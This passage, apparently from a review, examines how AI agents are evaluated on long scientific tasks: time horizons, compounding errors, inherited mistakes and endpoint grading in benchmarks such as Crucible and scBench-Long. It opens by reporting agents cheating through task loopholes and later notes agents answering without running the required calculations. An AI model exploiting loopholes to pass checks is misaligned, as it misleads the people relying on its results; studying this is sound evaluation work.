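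METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), reports estimates of 11.3 hours and 270 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

A tester can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Counting it as a failure describes the run fairly, but the agent might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had not been there. Leaving such runs out could overstate the agent's ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. The surest remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

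Treating some runs differently can have such a large effect because the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so the horizon is an extrapolation for an agent that solves most of them. For example, if the slope is still 0.6 and the agent solves 60% of the 16-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is about 26 hours. If the tester reclassifies some runs and the success rate on those tasks rises to 90%, the horizon jumps to about 200 hours, although the agent never attempted a task nearly that long.

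### Doublings of unequal difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without this assumption. It estimates from the data how difficulty changes with human time, requiring only that difficulty never falls as time increases. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

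Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's formula did, but much of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models, so the flat stretch hardly affects current horizons. But it shows that the relationship can fail over part of the range, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will hold for tasks longer than those METR has used.

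Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, that benchmark scores may put models in the right order but do not show how far apart they are. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI divides GPT-5's three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and suggests that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder". The ratio is correct for the time humans need, but METR's data give no reason to think that difficulty grew by the same factor.

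### Timing scientific work

METR's collection includes at least one scientific task, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which took people nine minutes. A few such tasks cannot establish a horizon for science, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. In some fields, human time may predict success poorly. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak relationship for questions about videos and for a broad range of office and other economic tasks. Developers of a science benchmark should therefore plot success against human time for its tasks before they report a horizon, because the 50% point means little if agents do about as well on the long tasks as on the short ones.

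Waiting is a bigger issue in science than in most programming. Suppose an expert spends 40 minutes preparing the protein-binding simulation described earlier, waits 20 hours while it runs and spends 20 minutes on the analysis. The task takes 21 hours from start to finish but only one hour of work. For the agent with the four-hour horizon, the curve predicts a 19% chance of success if the task counts as 21 hours and 77% if it counts as one. Running the simulation for twice as long would nearly double the elapsed time without adding any decisions.

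Working time is the better guide to difficulty, but it leaves out the delay a mistake can cause. An expert who forgot the salt may find out a day later and have to start again. An agent with a two-day limit would have time for only one retry. It makes sense to publish working time and waiting time separately and to fit the horizon to working time. The distinction matters even more when a benchmark replaces an instrument with stored data. The agent then gets sequencing results in seconds that the human expert waited overnight for, so the expert's elapsed time no longer describes the agent's task.

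Experts also differ greatly in speed. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The measured horizon therefore depends on which experts are timed. If insiders do every task ten times as fast as outsiders, an agent with a four-hour horizon by the outsiders' times has a 24-minute horizon by the insiders' times, with the same successes and failures. METR times people who are new to the project, as a recent hire would be. In science, a specialist who computes binding energies every week has scripts and habits that a good chemist new to the method lacks. Either could serve as the reference, as long as the benchmark's developers state whom they timed and what resources those people had.

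In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much such differences matter. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so it does not change the trend. The trend could change if stronger experts had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. METR also ignores the times of people who failed, and accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

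Timing experts is expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of about 460 attempts at their main group of tasks, only 286 gave a usable time. Timing a week-long research task would cost much more. If four specialists each spend 40 hours on one and two of them fail, 160 hours of work yield two timings.

Asking experts to estimate the time is much cheaper than timing them. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR relies on expert estimates for 29% of its tasks. But errors in the estimates can affect the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that comes with estimated times, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days for the same period on their own tasks. They think the main reason is that the estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons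 too short. Developers of a science benchmark can guard against this by also timing experts on some of the tasks with estimates, both short and long.

A software horizon would be a poor forecast for research even if the times were accurate, because research is messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a limited resource the agent could use up. For each additional point, the success rate was about eight percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, but the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

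The gap may be large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks and the ways of measuring them differ, so messiness may not explain the whole gap. But a laboratory that used METR's horizon to forecast its own projects could be wrong by a similar factor.

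Benchmarks without reliable human times can still place agents on a common scale. Nguyen and Fithian describe a procedure that first estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures, much as examiners do for test questions and pupils. It then relates difficulty to human time. The designers of a science benchmark could publish the ability estimates straight away, although these have no natural unit. If they later timed experts on a sample of tasks, they could check whether difficulty rises with human time before converting abilities into hours.

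## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

Agents usually do worse on longer tasks, as almost every model did on SciAgentBench. This is partly because a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, so success would fall even if the steps were no harder than those of a short task. If success falls by more than this effect would produce, the rest of the decline needs another explanation.

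Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and the task fails if any step fails. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. The probability of completing the task falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | 12 steps | 50 steps | Steps until success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 0.5% | 7 |
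| 95% | 54% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 89% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can finish. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task that an agent can finish with a 50% success rate ten times longer.

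### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, that every step is necessary, and that the agent never fixes its mistakes. Real tasks violate all of these assumptions.

If some steps in a task are harder than others, the average success rate per step overestimates how often the agent finishes the task. When eleven steps never fail and one succeeds 40% of the time, the average is 95%, but the agent finishes 40% of its tasks, not the 54% it would finish if every step succeeded 95% of the time. If some tasks are harder than others, the average underestimates success. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right with familiar software and 91% with unfamiliar software, and half the tasks are of each kind. The average is again 95%, but the agent finishes 60% of 12-step tasks and 31% of 50-step tasks.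 Nearly all the 50-step tasks it finishes use familiar software.

Some mistakes do no harm, like the stray letter that turned acetic acid into an equally weak acid. Others can be fatal unless the agent notices them. Suppose it gets one retry whenever it notices a mistake, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If it notices a share c of its mistakes, its success per step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × c × p. For p = 95%:

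| Mistakes the agent notices | 12 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 8% |
| Half | 73% | 26% |
| All | 97% | 88% |

This is why it matters so much whether a tool returns an error message. But the table overstates how much retries help, because an agent that misunderstood a step may well misunderstand it again or have no time for another attempt.

### More steps, harder steps and a worse starting point

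Success may fall on longer tasks because the agent has more chances to err, but long tasks may also contain harder steps. In the protein-binding simulation, the agent has to decide where on the protein to put the drug, and the three-acid task has no comparable step. The agent's earlier actions may also make a given step harder. By the time it adds salt, it has read the output of several programs and may be working on a structure it has already damaged.

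Peng and colleagues recommend a different control for each cause. To see how much of the drop compounding explains, a tester measures each step separately and multiplies the success rates. To rule out harder steps, the tester compares short and long tasks whose steps the agent passes equally often. To test for an effect of history, the tester keeps a step the same and changes what came before it, for example by clearing the earlier text or replacing the agent's files with correct ones.

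Lengthening one kind of task doesn't by itself show why success falls. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet's success on tasks in a physical setting fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4% as researchers lengthened them. Using one kind of task makes it less likely that the steps became harder, but the rest of the drop could have come from either errors compounding across steps or the effect of the agent's growing history on later steps.

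### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measurement. The tester divides a task into stages and runs the agent on each from a *prepared start*, a correct intermediate state that the tester supplies. If the agent passes stage i with probability qᵢ, the predicted success rate for the whole task is the product of all the qᵢ. The same agent then does the whole task from the beginning. The *horizon residual* is

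ln(predicted success / observed success)

A residual of zero means compounding accounts for the result. If the residual is positive, the agent did worse on the whole task than its work on the parts would suggest. If it is negative, the agent did better, perhaps because it went back and fixed a mistake.

In the paper's example, an agent has to make four independent repairs to a program and succeeds at each 80% of the time from a prepared start. It should therefore complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of full runs. If it completes them in only 10%, the residual is the log of the predicted rate over the actual rate, ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. Compounding alone would make it fail 59% of the time, so the other 31 percentage points of failure need a different explanation.

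If the tester can also check each stage during the full runs, the residual can be divided into one part per stage, ln(qᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the success rate at that stage among full runs that passed all the earlier ones. Peng and colleagues suppose that the parts are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The largest belongs to the third repair, which the agent would then pass 44% of the time in full runs, compared with 80% from a prepared start. The cause may be earlier, such as an edit during the first repair that did no harm until the third. But the 0.2 for the first repair can't be an effect of earlier work, because the first repair is where the run starts. A more likely reason is that the prepared start specified which repair to make, while in the full run the agent had to work that out.

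The residual is also hard to measure precisely. Its variance is approximately

Σ (1 − qᵢ) / (mᵢ qᵢ) + (1 − P) / (m₀ P)

where mᵢ is the number of runs at stage i, m₀ the number of full runs and P the observed success rate. With 50 runs of each repair and 50 full runs, the four stages contribute 0.02 to the variance and the full runs contribute 0.18. The 95% interval goes from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent could be doing anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times worse than predicted. Raising the number of full runs to 200 narrows this to between 2.5 and 7 times. The formula assumes that all runs are independent, which usually makes the uncertainty look too small. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend estimating it by resampling whole tasks.

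The comparison is not very informative when the predicted success rate is close to zero. An agent that passes each of 20 stages 70% of the time should finish the whole task about once in 1,250 runs. A hundred failures in a row would therefore be expected from compounding, and the logarithm of the ratio would be undefined because the observed success rate is zero. The test would be more useful with fewer or easier stages.

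Stages may also fail to fit together. For example, the tester's prepared start for the protein simulation might use one set of formulas for the forces between atoms, while the agent uses a different but equally good set in its own full runs. Scores on the later stages then measure how well the agent continues a simulation it would not have set up itself. Peng and colleagues note that two reasonable choices of prepared starts could give residuals with opposite signs. They would accept a conclusion only if the sign is the same for every choice the tester listed in advance.

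### Mistakes in the text the model reads

To isolate execution, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning and gave the model all the information it needed. On each turn, the model received a five-letter word, looked up its number in a list in the prompt and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance of a run without mistakes would not have fallen to half until turn 69. The models made mistakes more often on later turns than on earlier ones.

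To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models were close to perfect, but smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text alone did some harm. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell for models of every size, and it fell further with more errors. This is strong evidence that earlier errors make later ones more likely, because the turn and the format stayed the same and only the correctness of the earlier answers changed.

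Models that reason before they answer largely avoided the effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' training may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helped. Current agents generally reason before acting, so the effect may matter less now. Earlier mistakes can still make their final results wrong, though. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a model could be marked correct on a turn and still have the wrong total.

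Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, most of them small or old, on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. Mittal tried three kinds of curve, and one like pⁿ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet on long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. A good fit to pⁿ is therefore weak evidence that each step is equally likely to succeed.

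Mittal also found that success fell more steeply with length when the model saw a shortened history, whereas removing old turns helped the non-reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A model keeping a running total needs only the latest number, but in other tasks the harness may delete text that the model needs later. For example, an agent halfway through a simulation can do without the progress messages of a finished program, but it still needs the temperature it chose.

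### Inherited mistakes in software

The best comparisons of working agents come from software, where a tester can restore a correct version of the code at any point. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, collected 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all of them three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. For each bug, the agent started either from code in which the project's developers had fixed all the earlier bugs, or from code that contained its own earlier fixes. Across seven models and three ways of managing the text, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs from correct code and 36.5% from their own. GPT-5.5 shows the pattern:

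| GPT-5.5 started from | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Its own earlier fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

The decline in the bottom row came from the code that the agent's earlier fixes left behind. Harder steps can't explain it, because the later bugs were easier than the earlier ones when the agent started from correct code. A long conversation can't explain it either, because the agent started a new one for each bug. When Jin and colleagues let agents keep the old conversation, the average was almost the same, 36.9%. When the researchers could trace a later failure to a single file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, since later tests can depend on details that the earlier bug report didn't mention.

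Despite this, the share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell only from 20.0% when each bug started from correct code to 17.0% when it started from the agent's own code. The first figure is in effect the prediction that Peng and colleagues ask for, because the agent had to fix every bug and started each one from correct code. The horizon residual is then ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16, which is close to zero. Most of the per-bug accuracy lost to inherited mistakes must have come from chains that would have counted as failures anyway, because the agent had already failed to fix an earlier bug.

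Jin and colleagues also count how many of the later failures were due to the chain. In one of the three set-ups, 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs were on bugs that the same model fixed when it started from correct code. They attribute all 318 to inherited mistakes. That overstates the count, because an agent that fixes a certain bug 60% of the time from any starting point will sometimes fail in the chain and succeed from correct code by luck. The drop in average accuracy is better evidence, because luck would affect both conditions equally.

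*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison over longer stretches of work. It used 98 development goals from seven software projects, with 9 to 23 per project. Agents scored roughly 80% or more when they started each goal from the project's official code, but at most 38% when they worked through a project continuously on their own code. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that many scientists use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when starting from the official code and 21.1% when working continuously.

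These percentages are partial credit, averaged over the goals. The best agents fully achieved only about 13% of the goals in continuous work. Compounding reduces the chance of achieving every goal but doesn't change the average score per goal, so the drop must come from something about continuous work that made the later goals harder. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but they broke more and more of what already worked. A tester can't calculate a horizon residual from these scores, because they aren't probabilities and can't meaningfully be multiplied.

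We don't know how far either result applies to science. A bad intermediate file in a sequencing analysis could do the same damage as bad code, but most laboratory analyses lack the thousands of tests that can reveal a broken function in most software projects.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Compounding can also be expressed in human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of work that the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, the half-life, which is the same as the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the half-life, and its 99% horizon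 about one-seventieth.

This simple curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable number. But it predicts 80% horizons about three times shorter than the 50% ones, while Kwa and colleagues found them to be four to six times shorter. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula for success on a task of length t:

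exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the scale, and k determines how the hazard changes. When k is 1, the hazard is constant. For every model, k was below 1, typically around 0.6, which would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. For humans, k was about 0.37.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that an agent's average failure rate per step can fall as runs get longer even if its failure rate, or hazard, is constant on every task. For example, an agent might get 99% of steps right with familiar software and 91% with unfamiliar software. If half its tasks use each kind, its average failure rate starts at 5% per step. Runs with unfamiliar software tend to fail sooner, so most runs that survive 12 steps involve familiar software, and the average falls to 3%. After 50 steps it is 1%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that none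 of the usual curves, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same tasks can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. This also works when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the second hour is safer than the first, so the single task with the same chance of success will be longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, that task will be shorter than two hours.

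Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the stronger models in the newer release, the matching task was typically about 1.4 hours long, which suggests a rising hazard. No model gave clear evidence of a falling one. In the older release, all five of the strongest models showed a clear rise, but in the newer data the result depends on the source of the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. Even a clear rise would have two possible explanations, because difficulty may simply grow faster than human time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Until then, a half-life is a usable rule of thumb near the 50% horizon, but researchers can learn little from it about what happens during a run.

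### The missing comparison in science

No one appears to have compared predicted and observed success on a scientific benchmark in the way Peng and colleagues propose. They found no study that had carried out the whole procedure, though their review mostly covers software.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question in biology. Each of its 97 tasks is a series of questions about a real dataset, usually between four and ten, and some of the questions build on earlier answers. The agent gets one question at a time in a single long session. The best of 14 combinations of model and harness had a mean score of 0.57 out of 1. All 14 scored 0.06 to 0.12 lower on the second question than on the first, and all did worse on questions that depended on earlier answers.

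Success may fall because agents build on earlier mistakes, or because later questions are harder, since an analysis often begins with something simple such as counting the samples. In a second version of the test, the agent was told when an answer was wrong and had up to three attempts at each question. This raised mean scores by 0.09 to 0.13. Part of the gain may have come from having better answers to build on, but some of it came directly from the extra attempts. An agent that failed three times went on to the next question with a wrong answer in its files.

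*MetaRigor* (2026) describes a test in which four systems each worked through seven cases of meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from many studies. The systems extracted data from the studies, assessed the risk of bias, combined the numbers, rated the certainty of the evidence and wrote a manuscript, using their own earlier output throughout. The researchers tested the search for studies separately, because mistakes there would have changed the evidence for every later stage. This kept search errors out of the later results, but the researchers did not rerun the later stages from correct inputs, so the effect of other inherited errors is unknown.

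Shaked and Nagisetty could run the missing comparison without building new tasks, because their agents write every answer to a file. Before each question, the harness would replace the earlier answers with correct ones. Comparing scores with and without this replacement would show how much the agent's earlier mistakes lower its score. The wrong answers would still be in the conversation, so a further set of runs should start a new conversation for each question.

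## What should count as success at the end of a scientific workflow?

A tester who wants to know how often an agent gets its work right can ignore the steps and check only what the agent leaves at the end. This is *endpoint grading*. Every kind of endpoint check lets some wrong work through and rejects some right work, as the three-acid task shows:

| Check | What passes | Wrong work that passes | Right work that fails |
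|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | "Chloroacetic acid" | A guess, one time in three | "Monochloroacetic acid", another name for the same compound |
| Number within a tolerance | Three free energies close to the reference values | Textbook values that the agent remembers | A sound method whose values are all 2 kcal/mol higher |
| Final files or state | A converged calculation for each acid | The run with the extra carbon atom, which also converged | Results saved in another format |
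| Controlled vocabulary | One choice from a fixed list of conclusions | A guess | A defensible conclusion that the list leaves out |
| Expert or model judgment | A report that the judge finds sound | A convincing report about the wrong molecule | A sound method that the judge doesn't know |

### Guesses and tolerances

Suppose an agent correctly works out the answer for some trios of acids and picks one of the three at random for the rest. If it passes 60 tasks out of 100, it probably worked out only about 40, because a third of its guesses on the other 60 would be right. Asking for the full order of the three acids cuts the chance of a lucky guess from one in three to one in six.

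Asking for the free energies makes blind guessing almost hopeless, but an agent can still recall the answers. Chemistry handbooks list the acidity (pKa) of all three compounds, and multiplying a pKa by 1.36 gives the free energy in kcal/mol at room temperature. An agent could therefore submit three correct numbers without running a calculation.

The tolerance also has to suit the question. With a tolerance of 2 kcal/mol, the run with the extra carbon would pass, since its value for chloroacetic acid is only 1.5 too high. It would fail with a tolerance of 1. But an agent that reports 4.8 for chloroacetic acid and 4.2 for formic acid is within 1 kcal/mol on both and still ranks them in the wrong order. To guarantee the right order, the tolerance would have to be below 0.6, half the gap between the two acids.

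Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well a fixed guess would score on one group of tasks in *Crucible*, a chemistry benchmark with 1,078 tasks. In this group, the agent predicts how much product a reaction will yield and passes if it is within 10 percentage points. Answering 83% every time would pass 26% of these tasks. Only one of the 14 models they tested matched that score, and it came second to last on the benchmark as a whole. The baseline is slightly generous because Liu and colleagues chose the best constant after seeing the answers. Even so, without it a reader might mistake a score of 26% for modest skill at predicting yields.

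### What Crucible checks

Crucible gives agents 75 chemistry tools and uses fixed rules, with no model as judge. The rules differ by type of task, as these examples show:

| Task | What passes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of a reaction or molecular shape | Within 1.0 kcal/mol of the reference | 0.81 |
| Energy barrier of a reaction | Within 2.0 kcal/mol of the reference | 0.83 |
| Structure of a molecule from its spectra | First candidate has the right atoms bonded together | 0.59 |
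| Conditions for a reaction | One of up to ten proposals matches every recorded reagent and solvent, with the temperature within 10 °C | 0.45 |
| Route for making a molecule | One of up to ten routes is identical to the one in a patent | 0.31 |

GLM-5.3 had the best overall score, 0.545. The 14 models did not include the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the scores are not an upper limit on what agents can do.

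Routes scored low partly because the check accepts only the patented route, although chemists can often make a molecule in several ways. The two DeepSeek models, which scored highest on these tasks, lost more credit for valid routes that differed from the patent than for unusable routes. Liu and colleagues list such answers separately, as "valid but not the reference", so readers can distinguish them from bad chemistry. The check on structures, by contrast, is too lenient because it compares only which atoms are bonded to which. A molecule with the wrong three-dimensional arrangement passes, even though that arrangement can determine whether a drug works.

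The energy checks accept any number close enough to the reference value, however the agent got it. In one run, GLM-5.3 had to find the energy difference between two forms of a molecule. Its first calculation, which took little compute, gave −5.39 kcal/mol, and a more careful combination of methods gave −4.8. The reference was −5.44, so both would have passed, and the first was closer. In another run, the software rejected four of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's eight planned calculations because they exceeded the computing budget. The agent filled the gap with an estimate and submitted 4.50, twice the reference value. That answer failed the check, but an improvised estimate within 1 kcal/mol of the reference would have passed.

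For tasks with no single right answer, Crucible uses other checks. In the optimisation tasks, the agent chooses reaction conditions, receives the yield that chemists measured under those conditions, and uses it to choose the next experiment. The score is

(y − r) / (m − r)

where y is the best yield the agent found, m the highest yield available, and r the best yield that the same number of random experiments would be expected to find. If random search would reach 70%, the maximum is 95% and the agent reaches 85%, the score is 15/25 = 0.6. An agent that does no better than random search gets zero. It also gets zero if it reports conditions that it never tested, so remembering the published optimum is not enough by itself, although a good memory could still tell it what to test first.

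Liu and colleagues took other precautions against shortcuts. Agents work offline, and the answers are stored outside their sandbox. The researchers removed 24,536 reactions whose input already contained a molecule the agent was supposed to identify. They also included seven design tasks that no molecule can satisfy, where the correct response is to submit nothing. Agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that the request was impossible.

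Finally, they ran every model again with the tools switched off, and none scored above 0.242. Agents can earn a fair amount of credit from knowledge and reasoning alone, but more than half of the best score depended on tools. This comparison doesn't show whether a particular answer came from a calculation, so the tester has to check the output files or the record of the run. That check matters because agents on MDGYM, a set of molecular-simulation tasks, sometimes answered without completing a simulation.

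### Recovering a published claim: scBench-Long

Much biological research ends in a claim about what cells are doing, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 21 tasks that end in such claims. The agent starts from raw or nearly raw single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. It gets background on the experiment and a short question, but is not told what method to use.

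The data come from five published studies, which cover immune cells that attack melanoma, gene regulation in immune cells, embryos that contain both human and monkey cells, the effect of age on lung tumours in mice, and the lungs of people who died of COVID-19. The researchers, who work at the biology software company LatchBio, repeated each analysis with the data the agent would receive and kept a published claim only if they could reproduce it.

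The agent answers by filling in a form with terms from a fixed vocabulary, such as the name of a cell state or the direction of an effect. A program marks the form as right or wrong, allowing for listed synonyms. The wrong options, or *distractors*, correspond to shortcuts an analyst might take, such as relying on textbook marker genes, picking the most abundant signal, using only one of two kinds of measurement, or treating a correlation as a cause. An educated guess is therefore more likely to be wrong than it would be with random wrong options, because the most familiar answer may be a distractor.

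Seventeen combinations of model and harness attempted each task three times. Of the 1,068 completed runs, 125 passed, or 11.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did best, with 16 of 63 runs (25.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 37%). No agent ever passed five of the tasks, while 26 of 51 runs passed the easiest one. All these models now have stronger successors. The results below include the two best combinations and show how unevenly the passes were spread:

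| Model and harness | Runs passed, of 63 | Tasks passed at least once, of 21 | At least twice | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, PI | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, PI | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, PI | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, PI | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

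Claude Opus 4.8 passed eight tasks at least once, which could benefit a laboratory that can independently recognise a right answer. It passed only two of them on every run, which matters more to a laboratory that wants to trust a single run. GPT-5.4 with PI passed six tasks, each exactly once.

Diks and colleagues tested five models under two harnesses each. For every model, the number of passes changed on three to six of the 21 tasks. Even GPT-5.5, which passed ten runs under each harness, solved different tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* adds that open-source harnesses with fewer tools tended to save time and money. It is uncertain how much of the change in passes came from the harness, because two sets of three runs under the same harness would also differ by chance, and the researchers don't report that comparison. SciWorkBench, the set of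 98 research tasks mentioned at the start, provides better evidence that the harness matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better in Codex than in Claude Code, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code. The direction of each difference was the same in biology, in chemistry and materials science, and in physics.

### Right parts, wrong claim

Agents on scBench-Long often found the relevant cells, signals or genes but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one task, they had to decide whether a single family of chemical signals dominated communication between human and monkey cells in the same embryo. No family dominated once the analysis accounted for the direction of the signals and for how many of each kind the reference database contained. Agents often named the family with the largest raw count, and only 2 of 50 runs passed.

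Another task concerned melanoma cells that researchers had collected while they were attached to immune cells. Genes that respond to low oxygen and genes involved in immune responses were more active in these cells than in single melanoma cells. The immune signal could mean that contact had changed the tumour cells, that tumour cells already showing this activity attract immune cells, or that some of the measured RNA came from the attached immune cell. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers collected the cells after they had joined. Agents often found plausible signals but treated them as evidence of cause and effect, and no run passed.

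In a third task, Diks and colleagues swapped two labels in the file that describes the cells and left the measurements unchanged. An agent that examined the data could discover that the labels didn't fit. Many agents instead changed their result back to match the biology literature, or followed the data partway and then generalised too far. Altering the data guards strongly against agents answering from memory, because the familiar answer is no longer right.

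Checking only that the programs had run and the files existed would have missed all of these mistakes. Giving credit for each correct intermediate result would have rewarded much of the work, even though the conclusions would have misled a researcher who acted on them.

### Why the endpoint stayed the score

Diks and colleagues also tested a more generous grading method. For each task, they listed decisions that any sound analysis should get right, such as comparing the correct groups of cells. Four language models then scored the runs against these lists. Only two of the 1,068 runs scored zero.

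Runs that passed the endpoint check had a mean rubric score of 75.9%, compared with 58.7% for runs that failed. The AUC was 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen passing run has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time. Of the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score, 47 (44%) passed, almost four times the overall pass rate. But a tester who accepted the top tenth instead of using the endpoint check would accept 59 failed runs and miss more than 70 that passed.

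The four judges' scores for the same run differed by only 7.6 percentage points on average, so disagreement among the judges can't explain much of the mismatch between their scores and the endpoint. The authors suspect that the scores partly reflect a run's style. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rubric score with PI than with Claude Code, but passed fewer runs.

They therefore kept the endpoint as the score and used the rubrics to study failures. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, whereas a rubric score depends on the judge and its prompt. The rule also leaves agents free to choose their method, but they acknowledge that it rejects valid conclusions nobody anticipated.

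The comparison cannot show that the endpoint is the better measure, because it treats the endpoint as the truth. If the accepted answer to a task were wrong, good analyses would be counted as failures despite their high rubric scores. The case for the endpoint depends on the work done to reproduce each claim. The 59 failed runs in the top tenth of rubric scores would be a good place to look for wrong answer keys.

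The company's sister benchmark, SpatialBench-Long, covers data that also record where in a tissue each measurement was taken. LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* reports a best result of 8 passes in 72 attempts and cautions that stronger models may find valid routes that the graders don't allow for. The developers keep notes on how they reproduced each claim so that they can revisit the answer if this happens.

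### A model as judge in SciWorkBench

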